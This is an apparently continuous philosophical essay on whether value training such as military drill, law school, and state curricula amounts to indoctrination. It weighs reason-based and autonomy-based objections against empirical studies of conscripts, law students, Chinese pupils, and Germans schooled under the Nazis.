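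Mill wanted people to keep a truth alive by hearing the objections from those who really believe them. Ranalli warns that pupils who hear the case for a flat earth in class may conclude that informed people take it seriously, and that a classroom debate about whether the Holocaust happened would mislead them in the same way. Even Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the arguments are on one side. Teachers can still explain the grounds for a belief without staging a debate. Children can learn that ships disappear hull first over the horizon, and White's three-year-old Jason can learn that pushing his sister hurts her, without hearing from a flat-earther or an egoist.

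A pupil who never understood her principle lacks a good, but she hasn't lost anything. Her schooling harms her in this respect only if she would otherwise have come to understand the principle. Some philosophers suspect that indoctrination often prevents such understanding. Seminar notes from Pomona College quote Callan and Arena, who describe indoctrination as a distortion in teaching that is likely to damage students' understanding of the subject, typically because the teacher cares too much about getting particular beliefs across. Taylor argues in *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) that closed-mindedness threatens understanding as well as knowledge. For example, a teacher who badly wants her class to believe in Kant's principle may avoid the hard questions about it, and pupils who would have enjoyed those questions may learn to avoid them too.

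The pupil's age matters too. Telling a four-year-old not to bite doesn't deprive her of moral understanding. But if she reaches eighteen and her school has done nothing to help her see why biting is wrong, she has a better case for saying that it has deprived her of that understanding.

### Whether the habit spreads

A person who gets used to dismissing objections to one value may start dismissing other things. We need evidence to know whether this happens to people who go through value training, but we can say which lessons are likely to spread.

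A lesson about *sources* easily spreads to unrelated matters. Dan learned that civilians who criticize the army don't know what they are talking about. If he has come to distrust civilians generally, he may discount a civilian doctor's advice to have his knees operated on and stop running as heavily as he discounted the inquiries, although her advice has nothing to do with orders. A lesson about *weight* is less likely to spread. A recruit who learns only that orders on duty outrank his own comfort has no reason to trust doctors less.

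Trainers can increase this distrust by predicting criticism. Raimondi describes the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on echo chambers, which are communities whose members trust one another and discredit everyone outside. Suppose a leader tells his followers that the newspapers will attack him. When the attack comes, they discount it because they expected it. They also trust him more because his prediction came true, and are readier to believe his later claims about medicine or money, even though the prediction showed only that he knew he was unpopular.

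Training can also improve reasoning about subjects it doesn't cover. Mill praised Cicero for studying his opponent's case at least as hard as his own, and most law students have to learn to do the same. A zealous advocate may therefore be unusually good at seeing both sides of a contract dispute or a family quarrel. But that skill wouldn't show that she can think critically about zealous advocacy, since her professors may have trained her to look for weaknesses in every position except that one.

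The risk of spread becomes an actual harm once Dan ignores his doctor and ruins his knees, even though the value he learned in training was sound. Lopez could answer that the damage came from a false belief, that civilians know nothing, so this is another harm from bad content. That is a fair description of Dan's case, but a judge who asked only whether a soldier should follow orders would have missed the harm. Lopez's answer also doesn't fit every case. A pupil whose teachers have made her ashamed of doubting may change the subject whenever a hard question comes up, in ethics or anywhere else, without holding any false belief about the people who ask.

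### When closed-mindedness is right

Responding to objections seems generally good, but Battaly argues in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* that closed-mindedness, though normally a vice, becomes a virtue in an epistemically hostile environment. An environment can be hostile by design, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the Ministry of Truth lies, or through neglect, as in *Idiocracy*, a film comedy about a future in which almost everyone is stupid. A person in Orwell's world who knows that two and two make four gains nothing by seriously considering every new argument that they make five.

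The two sergeants illustrate her point. An inquiry should count as twenty-to-one evidence only if its findings depend on the facts. If an enemy forged both reports, and would have forged the same reports whatever the facts were, they are worthless as evidence. Dan, who slipped from 95 per cent to 94.5, then judged them far better than Ruth did. If the enemy sent such forgeries to all thousand trainees, 950 of them would give up a true theory by reasoning as Ruth did.

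Soldiers are sometimes in such an environment. A prisoner of war's captors may control all his news and tell him every day that his unit has abandoned him. If he took each report at face value, he would soon lose faith in his comrades. Training to ignore what his captors say serves him well, as long as he doesn't also ignore his sister's letters when he gets home.

Battaly isn't offering a general excuse. She thinks our own environment is still far from Orwell's, though it may be hostile for some people. The cult recruit also believes she is surrounded by liars, because her leader has told her so. As Raimondi reports, Nguyen thinks that once people accept such a story about outsiders, the rest of their reasoning is surprisingly close to rational. A judge therefore needs to find out whether the story is true. She can ask how often these particular critics have lied, whether the trainee has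 ever checked, and whether his trainers told him to distrust everyone or only people with a record of dishonesty. Establishing that the value is sound doesn't answer any of these questions.

Jeremy Fantl defends closed-mindedness even where nobody is lying. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), he counts a person as open-minded towards an argument if she would lose confidence in her view after finding every step compelling and failing to spot a flaw. He argues that losing confidence is often the wrong reaction. If you know something, any argument against it is misleading, and you may still know it even when you can't say where the argument goes wrong. This is especially so if you are not an expert, because non-experts often miss flaws. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's argument that nothing moves, but they are right to keep believing that things do.

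An older puzzle, due to Saul Kripke, suggests that this reasoning can go too far. If I know something, then I know that all the evidence against it is misleading, so it seems that I should resolve now to ignore any such evidence I come across later. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know something today but no longer know it after reading tomorrow's newspaper, and then I am no longer entitled to ignore what I read. Fantl thinks that knowledge often survives such evidence, but not always.

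Fantl's permission applies only to people who know, so it covers the pupil only if she knows her principle and doesn't merely have a true opinion. If she would have absorbed whatever her school taught, and the school chose its principles carelessly, she is right by luck, and many philosophers would deny that she knows. If her teachers had good grounds and would not have taught her a falsehood, she may know her principle on good authority, as most of us know that the earth goes round the sun. Closed-mindedness about the same truth can therefore be reasonable in a pupil of one school and unreasonable in a pupil of another.

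People who hold required values may not need Fantl's permission to be closed-minded, because Battaly counts people as closed-minded only if they fail to engage with *relevant* options. A woman who refuses to discuss torturing her neighbour's cat is not closed-minded by this definition. Battaly would say that refusing might be callous or uncivil if the person asking is sincere and troubled, but that is a different fault.

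None of this defends the sergeant's decision to turn down his sister's offer. Battaly and Fantl defend people who shut out falsehoods and misleading arguments, and her offer was neither.

A person can reason badly and still behave well. Ranalli points out that dogmatism can be good or bad for someone's grasp of the truth, for their morals, and for their own well-being, in any combination. Suppose a man took his belief in racial equality from his parents without thinking about it, and walks away whenever somebody argues against it. A philosopher may fairly criticize how he holds the belief, but his neighbours may be glad that he holds it so firmly, and he may be happier for it.

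### Epistemic innocence

Philosophers of psychiatry have developed a more limited defence of badly formed beliefs. Lisa Bortolotti calls a delusion *epistemically innocent* if it brings a significant epistemic benefit that the person could not have had otherwise. One of her examples is a musician who was paralysed in an accident and became convinced that his former partner was still with him and that they had married. The belief was false and resisted all evidence, but it may have protected him from despair and so allowed him to keep talking to people and learning about the world. Calling the delusion innocent implies that he would have known less without it, but not that he was right to believe it.

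Indoctrinated beliefs can also resist evidence, so perhaps some of them are innocent too. The best candidates seem to be the basic principles of reasoning. Ranalli notes that teachers may have to get pupils to accept some of these without challenge before the pupils can think critically about anything. That ability is an enormous benefit, and it is hard to see how else pupils could get it. But they only need to start from these principles, and would gain nothing from being unable to question them later. If indoctrination means producing closed minds, teaching the principles as starting points is not indoctrination. Hand, who defines indoctrination by its outcome, can therefore accept that children must take some things on trust and still reject the claim that indoctrination is sometimes desirable.

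Lopez's definition allows for innocent indoctrination more easily, because someone can acquire a freestanding value without becoming closed-minded. Suppose a woman's friends set out to make her love opera and take her every week until she does. She begins to notice when a singer is holding back for the last act, and to understand why a dull passage in the strings matters an hour later, which she could hardly have learned while she was bored. Her friends gave her no argument for loving opera, but they put her in a position to appreciate reasons for loving it that she could not have appreciated before. That weakens the complaint that they bypassed her reason, but it wouldn't excuse them for also convincing her that only fools enjoy folk songs. She would then hear less in other music, and she could have come to love opera without that loss.

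## Checking what value training does to people

Lopez's defence of boot camp and law school depends on the assumptions that the training changes what people care about, that they mostly confine their new values to the job, and that they could still give those values up. His evidence is largely his own experience, but psychologists and economists have tested parts of these assumptions on conscripts, law students and schoolchildren. Most of these researchers measured personality traits or political attitudes, which are only a rough guide to values, since a man can become more irritable without caring about anything new.

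### Whether the training changes people or attracts them

Soldiers may differ from civilians simply because the army attracts a certain kind of person. *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1971 study in which Goertzel and Hengst compared American officer cadets with other undergraduates. The cadets were more authoritarian, intolerant and aggressively nationalistic. But they had chosen to train as officers, and they may have been that way before their training began.

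Germany offered a better comparison. Until 2011 most young men there had to do military service, but conscientious objectors could do civilian work instead. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military training and personality trait development*, tested young men's personalities at school and again after their service. Those who went into the army were already less agreeable (roughly, less considerate and cooperative) than those who chose civilian service. Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, give the gap as 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average future soldier was less agreeable than about 61 per cent of the men who chose civilian service.

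To isolate the effect of military service, Jackson and colleagues matched 241 soldiers with 628 people doing civilian service whose personalities had been similar beforehand. Fradera (2012), in *Be all you can be*, reports that two years later both groups had become more agreeable, as people of that age usually do, but the soldiers by only 0.21 standard deviations and the civilians by 0.32. Both groups had also become more conscientious and less neurotic, by similar amounts. A recruit's family may therefore credit the army for changes that would have happened anyway as he matured.

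The 0.11 difference between the two gains is less than half the gap that existed before service began, and the army may not have caused it. If civilian service meant looking after patients or old people, it might have made men kinder than they would otherwise have become, which could explain the difference even if the army had no effect on the soldiers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does The Military Make The Man*, Jackson calls the changes small and declines to say whether they are good or bad. Less agreeable people may have more trouble with friends and partners, but some evidence suggests that they do better in their careers.

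Schult and Sparfeldt looked for the same effect in a national panel survey and didn't find it. The 55 soldiers in their sample started out 0.33 standard deviations less agreeable than the 74 men doing civilian service. Over four years, the soldiers' average rose from 5.08 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale while the civilians' fell from 5.38 to 5.20, but chance could easily explain both changes. Their sample included men from every type of school, whereas Jackson and colleagues had studied only those heading for university. But the sample was far too small to detect a difference of 0.11 reliably, the survey used only three questions per trait, and the paper appeared in a series without external referees. The result should make us less confident of the original finding, but it isn't strong enough to justify rejecting it.

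Argentina used to choose its conscripts by lottery. Each year a public draw assigned a number between 1 and 1,000 to every combination of the last three digits of a national identity number, and the government called up the healthy young men whose numbers were above a cut-off. Men on either side of the cut-off should therefore have been alike, on average, before any of them served. In 2018 Ertola Navajas and colleagues surveyed 1,133 men from age groups that had faced this lottery at eighteen, at least 24 years after any of them could have been called up. Those who had served were more likely to support compulsory service, coups against civilian governments, and violence to settle conflicts. They were also less tolerant, and more disciplined, conservative, authoritarian and belligerent.

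This is much better evidence that military service changes people than any comparison involving volunteers. Its main weakness is that only 6 per cent of the men invited took part. The invitation didn't mention the army, and the share of respondents with lottery numbers above the cut-off was close to the share in the population, so selective answering probably doesn't explain the result. However, the oldest conscripts served under a military dictatorship, and they may have picked up ideas about coups that conscripts elsewhere wouldn't. The lottery also measures the effect of the whole period of service, including the company and the time away from ordinary work, so it can't isolate the effect of the drill.

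Sheldon and Krieger (2004), in *Does legal education have undermining effects on law students?*, could not randomly assign students to law school, but they measured them on arrival. The new students were happier than a comparison group of undergraduates, but by the end of the first year their well-being had dropped sharply. The drop went together with less interest in the work for its own sake, more concern with appearances and less concern with serving the community.

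Law school evidently doesn't just attract unhappy people. But the comparison with undergraduates can't rule out that the first year of medical school might have had the same effect. A correlation also can't show whether the students became unhappy because their values changed or the other way round. If law school did cause the drop, it harmed these students, however defensible a lawyer's values are, but the cause might be the workload or the grading curve rather than the change in values. Schult and Sparfeldt found a smaller drop among German soldiers, whose life satisfaction fell from 7.42 to 7.11 on a scale from 0 to 10, about as much as that of the men in civilian service.

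Schoolchildren have less say in what they study. Nearly every Chinese province introduced a new politics curriculum for pupils starting senior high school, in different years between 2004 and 2010. The government openly intended it to shape pupils' values. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, one to four years after they had left school. They compared students who had started senior high school just before and just after their province switched, and used provinces that didn't switch in those years to account for general changes in opinion.

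Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The new curriculum had moved these attitudes by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. It didn't reliably change students' sense of national identity, and it didn't make them keener to protect the environment, though the government had wanted both.

Only 18.6 per cent of the students invited had answered. The researchers later gave a paper survey to 347 who hadn't, and 8 of the 12 effects they estimated went in the same direction as before. Students may also have given answers they thought safe, but 65 per cent rated their trust in local government at three or lower out of five, which suggests that many were willing to be critical.

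### Whether the change stays within the job

The Argentine results suggest that soldiers keep their military values after they leave the service. Decades later, the conscripts still differed from other men in their general tolerance and their politics. *Conscription and Crime* (Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky, 2009) used the same lottery and found that conscription made men more likely to acquire a criminal record. Ertola Navajas and colleagues suggest that both findings may reflect the same traits, which lead to crime only in a small number of men. But conscripts also lost a year or more of work or study, and some may have turned to crime because they had fallen behind in the job market rather than because of anything the military taught them.

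Some of the changes in the law students had little to do with practising law. Concern with appearances isn't part of zealous advocacy, and the professors Lopez describes don't try to teach it. If law school did increase it, that was an unintended side effect, so it wouldn't count as indoctrination on Lopez's definition, though it might still be what a graduate's old friends like least about her.

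Evidence about how former soldiers run companies is contradictory. Ertola Navajas and colleagues cite Benmelech and Frydman, who found that companies run by chief executives with military experience invest less and borrow slightly less than others. They also cite Malmendier, Tate and Yan, who found that such executives borrow significantly more. Many of these executives also chose to join the military, so any differences may have existed before they served.

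The change in China was narrower. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more than other students did, but didn't have more trust in banks, charities, foreign investors or people in general. They were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their scepticism about markets. Their political activity, such as voting and joining political groups, hadn't reliably changed, so we can't simply infer behaviour from a change in opinion. But Cantoni and colleagues point out that undergraduates in Beijing have few chances to take part in politics, so their new attitudes could still affect what they do.

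The effects of military life also depend on whom trainees live and work with. Ertola Navajas and colleagues report that Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth studied Norwegian soldiers and found that men became more egalitarian about women when the army randomly assigned them to work with female soldiers. Carrell, Hoekstra and West found that white cadets at the US Air Force Academy were more likely to choose a black roommate if the academy had randomly given them one in their first year. So military service doesn't necessarily make people intolerant, even if it did so in Argentina, and someone judging a particular soldier would need to know whom he lived and worked with.

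None of these researchers tested whether people who learn to discount one kind of reason go on to discount others, as Dan did when he ignored his doctor. A conscript who became less tolerant may reason as well as before, but from different premises.

### Whether people can still change their minds

Several of these changes lasted. Jackson and colleagues found that soldiers were still less agreeable than comparable civilians five years after training, and the Argentine conscripts still differed from other men after several decades. But we need to know more than how long a value lasts, because many people love the same person for forty years without being closed-minded about it.

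The most disturbing evidence that instilled values persist comes from Germany. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 covering about 5,300 people. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most extreme answers to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 3.6 per cent of people born outside the 1930s met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher after allowing for education and other differences.

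Nazi propaganda had the most effect where people were already prejudiced. Voigtländer and Voth compared places by the vote share of anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912. They estimate that where those parties had won ten percentage points more of the vote, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among everyone else. The same lessons can evidently have very different effects depending on what pupils and their families already believe.

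Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and youth organizations caused most of the effect, partly because it was no larger in places with more radios, cinema seats or party members. This evidence is indirect. Schooling changed everywhere, so no group of the same age escaped the change, and these children also lived through war and defeat. Some will have learned their anti-Semitism at home. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) reports evidence that parents pass it on to their children.

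The committed anti-Semites had lived for half a century in a country where evidence against Nazi teaching was easy to find. This suggests they resisted the evidence, though the surveys didn't record how they responded to it. About nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites by this definition. Some of them may have believed what they learned at school and later changed their minds, while others may never have believed it, so we can't tell from the study how hard it was to give up the belief. The belief was also false and vicious, so loyalty to one's unit may not last in the same way.

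A lasting change isn't even a sign of poor reasoning if people had good grounds for it. The word "election" appeared twice in China's old politics textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who had used the new ones were more likely to know about elections for village heads and local congresses. Someone who learns that her country holds elections she had never heard of has some reason to consider it more democratic, though how good a reason depends on how free the elections are.

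The curriculum's effect was not detectably smaller among students who followed foreign media. Those students could easily find out what the textbooks left out. They may have learned to dismiss it, or they may have considered it and remained unconvinced, and a survey of their opinions can't distinguish the two.

### Separating a value from the way people learned it

Conscripts, law students and pupils in Nazi Germany were all taught a set of values in a particular way, so we can't separate the effects of the values from those of the teaching by comparing these groups with other people. Even if an army did make its recruits worse at considering objections, we wouldn't know whether the cause was the values or the shouting used to teach them.

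Cantoni and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of what students were taught from the effect of memorizing it. The reform was meant to bring in more discussion and less memorizing, but students who used the new textbooks described their lessons much as students who used the old ones did, because everyone was still preparing for the university entrance exam. The researchers could therefore attribute the change in attitudes to the books' content. But they had no group that studied the same books mainly through open discussion, so they couldn't say how much the memorizing mattered.

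Answering that question would require varying both the value and how it is taught. An army could teach two groups of recruits to put the unit first, and two others to rely on their own judgement in the field. Within each pair, instructors would use ridicule and punishment with one group, and argument and example with the other. If both groups taught by ridicule and punishment became worse at considering objections, that would be good evidence against Lopez's view that training does no damage to reasoning when the value is sound. If both groups taught loyalty became worse, loyalty itself would be the more likely cause.

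There is reason to expect the method to matter, at least for well-being. *Understanding the Negative Effects of Legal Education on Law Students* (Sheldon and Krieger, 2007) applies self-determination theory to law school. The theory holds that people generally do better when they act from their own interests and choices than when they feel controlled. If it is right, two law schools could teach zealous advocacy equally thoroughly, yet one school's students could end up much happier than the other's. But happiness is not a reliable guide to how clearly a student thinks, so measuring well-being wouldn't settle whether either school had damaged anyone's reasoning.

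### What a judge should ask to see

A judge should first ask for evidence from both before and after the training. If the sergeant has put his unit above his family for years, it matters whether he already treated his football team that way at seventeen. A questionnaire from the week he enlisted would help, and so would old letters or a conversation with his sister. His own memory is less reliable, because he now recalls his younger self from a soldier's point of view.

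She also needs a good comparison group, such as people who applied for the same course but had to wait a year for a place, since they probably resemble those who got in. Without one, she may mistake ordinary growing up for an effect of the training. Anyone who had measured only the German soldiers would have concluded that the army made them more agreeable.

Even an excellent comparison measures only an average effect. The German difference of 0.11 standard deviations could mean that service held back every soldier's agreeableness slightly, or that it made a few men much harsher and didn't affect the rest. So the judge can use a study to learn what to look for, but she still has to examine each graduate.

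Checking whether a value has stayed within the job requires asking about decisions unrelated to the job. Suppose the law graduate sells her old car to a neighbour, who asks whether it has been in any accidents but forgets to ask about the brakes, which are failing. If she keeps quiet because he should have worded his question better, she is treating him as she would opposing counsel. One such sale is weak evidence, because people who have never studied law also hide faults in cars they sell. The evidence would be stronger if she used to volunteer such information before law school, or if her classmates had changed in the same way while similar people outside law school hadn't.

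Evidence of how people respond to counter-evidence is the hardest to find, though it would not be especially hard to collect. Researchers could give some graduates a careful report that undermines a theory behind their training, and give others a sloppy report with the same conclusion. People who respond to reasons should lose more confidence after reading the careful report. Someone like Dan would lose hardly any after reading either, and a gullible person would lose a lot after reading either. The researchers should also test people who never had the training, because most of us are somewhat too quick to find fault with reports we dislike.

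This wouldn't work for a value that doesn't rest on any theory, such as the sergeant's devotion to his comrades. Researchers could instead ask soldiers who stayed in the army to write the best case for leaving, and then show what they wrote to soldiers who left. If those who left recognize their own reasons, the ones who stayed can at least understand the alternative. If those who left find only descriptions of weakness and selfishness, but recognize their reasons in what similar people without the training wrote, the judge has grounds to suspect that the training closed the soldiers' minds.

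## Testing for a violation of autonomy

Suppose a sergeant's loyalty to his unit is defensible, and he weighs reasons as well as he did before he enlisted. He may still object that nobody had the right to change what he cares about. On an autonomy-based account, his complaint can be justified even if the change was for the better, because the complaint is about who had the authority to make the change. Lopez returns to his fence around a thicket of confusion. Even if the fence keeps people only from mistakes, they can tell the builder, "you've got no right to put up a fence in the first place."

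The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) defines autonomous agents as self-governing, and adds that people can govern themselves without being able to tell right from wrong. Likewise, a country that governs itself badly is still independent, and a neighbour that invades to improve its laws violates that independence. *Prohibition, Accommodation or Transformation?* (Wareham, 2017) adopts Ben Colburn's view that an autonomous person decides for herself what makes a life valuable and lives by that decision. Wareham thinks that autonomy matters because it makes people responsible for the direction of their lives, and that bypassing someone's will insults her dignity.

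A person's authority over their own values may have limits. Imagine a man who doesn't care about other people's pain until his brother secretly gives him a drug that makes him care. One view is that he had no claim to remain indifferent to cruelty, so he can't complain about his new value, though he might complain about being drugged. Another is that he did have a claim, but his family's safety outweighed it. Autonomy-based accounts are therefore easier to defend for optional values, such as a love of opera, because other people rarely need a person to hold them.

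### Three complaints

The sergeant might mean that he never agreed to the change. A conscript can say this, and so can a volunteer whose recruiter lied to him.

He might instead mean that the training bypassed his judgement. A student who freely chose law school can make this complaint if her professors mocked her until she gave up her scruples. On a reason-based account, this matters if it damages her reasoning. The autonomy objection is that her professors treated her judgement as an obstacle when the decision was hers.

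Or he might mean that he never accepted the result as his own. The philosopher R. S. Peters described autonomy as regulating one's life by "rules which one has accepted for oneself". A former recruit who still treats every written order as final, and wishes he didn't, is living by a rule he hasn't accepted.

A person can have one of these complaints without the others. For example, a conscript who is convinced by good arguments for loyalty during training never agreed to be trained, but the training engaged his judgement and he accepts the result.

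Accepting a value as one's own doesn't require examining it at length. Merry argues in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* that even heavy moral instruction can leave people autonomous, as long as they can appreciate the reasons they act on and don't hold their beliefs solely on someone else's authority. Merry also notes that autonomy varies with the setting. A grown woman may think for herself everywhere except in her elderly parent's home. Similarly, a soldier might discuss his loyalty freely with his sister but be unable to question it in front of his old drill instructor, so anyone assessing his autonomy should talk to him in more than one place.

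In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett explains lost autonomy as subjection to a foreign will. Someone who gets you to do something does not subject you to their will as long as you could understand what they intend and how they mean to achieve it, and wouldn't reject their intention if you knew of it. So a hypnotist you hire to stop you smoking does not subject you to a foreign will, even though hypnosis isn't rational persuasion. But someone who forces a religious fundamentalist to listen to sound arguments for atheism does, because she cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence. On this account, bypassing people's judgement is usually objectionable because most people would reject it.

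The degree of subjection depends on how strongly the person rejects the influence, how much more likely it makes the intended result, and how specific that result is. A professor who hopes her students will find some part of the law to care about exercises little control over them. If she wants them all to withhold the photograph when opposing counsel forgets to define "documents", and trains them so thoroughly that they almost certainly will, she exercises much more.

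This test is hard to apply to value training, because a successful graduate has been taught to approve of what his instructors intended and so won't reject it. Garnett therefore adds that failure to reject an influence doesn't count if it is itself the result of subjection to a foreign will. To apply the test to a contented soldier, we have to look at how he became contented.

### Whether history matters

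Flew thought that whether someone understands something depends only on what she can do or say now, not on how she reached that state of mind. Lopez extends this to values. If one person reasons her way to a value, another acquires it from a blow on the head, and both end up in exactly the same state, he sees no difference in how they hold it.

Flew is right that understanding doesn't depend on its history. If a magic pill gave a surgeon all of her knowledge, she could operate as well as her colleagues. But ownership and authority often depend on history. A stolen bicycle can be exactly like one that the rider paid for, but the rider doesn't own it. Even Lopez grants that his magic wand might fail to respect people's autonomy. So someone can accept Flew's point and still think that history matters to autonomy.

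The standard test is to imagine two people whose minds are alike but whose histories differ. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes Ann, who works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as pleased to do so.

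For Harry Frankfurt, Beth's history makes no difference. The philosopher Taylor Cyr explains that, on Frankfurt's account, acting with free will depends on the structure of a person's desires when she acts. She must want to do what she is doing and also want that desire to move her. Beth meets this condition as fully as Ann does. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) takes Frankfurt to deny that we need to distinguish between such people, though Frankfurt was discussing free action and responsibility rather than autonomy in particular.

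Mele thinks we do need to distinguish between them. On his account, a person doesn't possess a value autonomously if it came to her in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her practically unable to get rid of it. He makes an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves. Beth didn't, so if she is stuck with her new devotion to philosophy, it is not autonomous.

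John Christman first proposed asking whether the person approved, or would have approved, of the way her value developed. Before she was brainwashed, Beth would have been appalled by it. Christman later proposed asking instead whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on it knowing how she acquired it. Weimer objects that the answer then depends on the person's present state of mind. If someone told Beth what the dean did, she might say she was grateful to him for saving her from a wasted life, but she would be judging him by the values his brainwashers gave her. A soldier who says his training was just what he needed may also be judging it by the values it gave him.

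Stefaan Cuypers and Ishtiyaque Haji also think that a value's history affects whether it is authentic. According to Lopez, they distinguish permissible from impermissible indoctrination by asking whether the indoctrination cuts off the person's moral responsibility. Lopez compares this test to litmus paper, which can show that something is an acid but not what makes it one.

Philosophers who discuss these cases are often arguing about blame, such as whether Beth would be to blame if her new ambition led her to steal a colleague's manuscript. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the view that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to moral responsibility, and McKenna (2012) argues that philosophers who think history matters have failed to discredit those who think it doesn't. But we could blame Beth for the theft and still think that the dean violated her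 autonomy. Similarly, Garnett holds that manipulated people may deserve praise and blame without being models of free agency.

Our unease about Beth might also have a simpler explanation. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada reports that many philosophers think manipulated people seem unfree because we believe the manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. In the story, Beth's mind works as well as Ann's, but it is hard to imagine brainwashing that does no damage. Someone who is uneasy about a real soldier should check whether they are uneasy because they think his reasoning is damaged, which would need its own evidence.

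Frankfurt is most convincing about whether a value is a person's own now. Suppose Beth learns what happened, thinks about it for a year, talks to people who knew her before, and decides to keep working as she does. We might then accept that the value is her own. But her later acceptance doesn't mean she agreed at the time, and the dean still had no right to do what he did.

A value can also begin autonomously and stop being autonomous later. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, a specialist in addiction who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, but she can't. Alice can't complain that she didn't consent, since she chose the addiction, but she no longer governs this part of her life.

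To deal with such cases, Mele once proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can get rid of it or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. Alice doesn't meet this condition, but a thoroughly trained soldier might, just because his training prevents him from ever judging it best to get rid of a desire. We could reply that his judgement isn't rational, but we would then need evidence that he can't respond to reasons. An autonomy-based account therefore has to rely on a reason-based one here, though not when the complaint is that he never agreed.

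### Arranging to love opera

Lopez's best cases for permissible indoctrination involve people who ask for it. In one, a man's wife loves opera, but he finds it excruciating and would rather listen to Willie Nelson. He goes to performances for her sake, but he thinks both their lives would be better if he enjoyed them. He can't simply decide to enjoy opera, so he tries hypnotherapy, joins opera clubs, and asks his friends to make him feel guilty whenever he stays at home. Eventually he comes to love opera for its own sake.

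In the other case, opera enthusiasts convince the man by argument that opera is the best form of music and that he ought to love it. He agrees with them but still puts on Willie Nelson. He takes the same steps as in the first case, with the same result.

Both men agreed to the hypnotherapy. It bypassed their judgement, but only after they had decided that it should, and both are happy with the result. Lopez concludes that in such cases the indoctrinator helps a person achieve aims he already had good reason to pursue.

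Someone influenced by Kant might object that the first man loves opera for the wrong reason, much as a man may do good deeds only to impress his neighbours. Lopez replies that the man *came* to love opera because he loves his wife, but now loves it for itself. This seems right. Plenty of people take up running to lose weight and later keep at it because they enjoy it. The philosopher of education D. C. Phillips disagrees, claiming that people whose values come from indoctrination don't act from the appropriate reasons. But we have no grounds for saying this of the man unless we know more about how he now listens to opera.

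Lopez later adds a third man, who hates opera and sees no reason to change. A patient and skilful indoctrinator turns him into an opera lover without violence and without his noticing. He then buys his tickets for *The Magic Flute* as cheerfully as the other two. Lopez says he differs from them because his new love doesn't express who he already was. On an autonomy-based account, a plainer objection is that nobody asked him whether he wanted to change.

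Asking for a change also sets limits on it. If the first man wanted to enjoy evenings out with his wife, and his hypnotist left him unable to enjoy any other music, the hypnotist did something he never authorized. A surgeon who has permission to remove an appendix may not also straighten the patient's nose, even if that improves it. The law student may have a complaint of this kind. She agreed to learn the law and sit through hard questioning, but it isn't clear that she agreed to let anyone change how much weight she gives her conscience.

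### The informed recruit

Military recruiters often tell teenagers about the benefits of service, but Lopez says they seldom mention that the training will fundamentally change how recruits think. He regards this omission as a clear violation of autonomy, but not as part of indoctrination itself, because it is only a way of getting reluctant people to turn up. He therefore considers a recruit who knows what the training will do to him and volunteers anyway. If the training doesn't violate this recruit's autonomy, then indoctrination doesn't necessarily violate autonomy.

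This is a fair way to argue about indoctrination in general. It helps less with an actual graduate, who may be one of the many people Lopez thinks didn't choose freely or didn't know enough. In that case, it matters a great deal what the recruiter said, whether the graduate had other ways to earn a living, and what would have happened if he had asked to go home.

Even an informed volunteer loses some future options. Lopez remarks that a soldier won't easily join the local anarchists' club. But becoming honest also makes it harder to be a scoundrel, and becoming a good husband makes it harder to be a playboy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, governing oneself doesn't guarantee a wider range of options later. The informed volunteer has chosen which options to give up, as self-governing people do all the time.

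Lopez accepts that volunteering for something doesn't always make it permissible. He thinks military training that produced mindless devotion to orders would probably be wrong even for people who asked for it. He also says that if someone asked for help in becoming absolutely devoted to David Koresh, the request would lessen the offence against autonomy but wouldn't make the indoctrination right. One reason is that such a person gives away the authority to make later decisions. In *On Liberty*, Mill similarly denied that people should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abandon it. An ordinary recruit gives up much less, provided he can still refuse unlawful orders and leave when his enlistment ends.

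### Consenting to a change in one's own standards

It is doubtful whether even a well-informed recruit can give informed consent to his training, because he will judge it partly by the values it gives him.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach us what we couldn't have known without having them, and also change what we care about. In one of her examples, you can become a vampire. Your friends who have become vampires tell you that they love it and would never go back. But they now have vampires' tastes, and you can't imagine a vampire's life well enough to compare it with your own. Paul concludes that we can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for us and picking the better one. A recruit who hears veterans praise the army has much the same problem.

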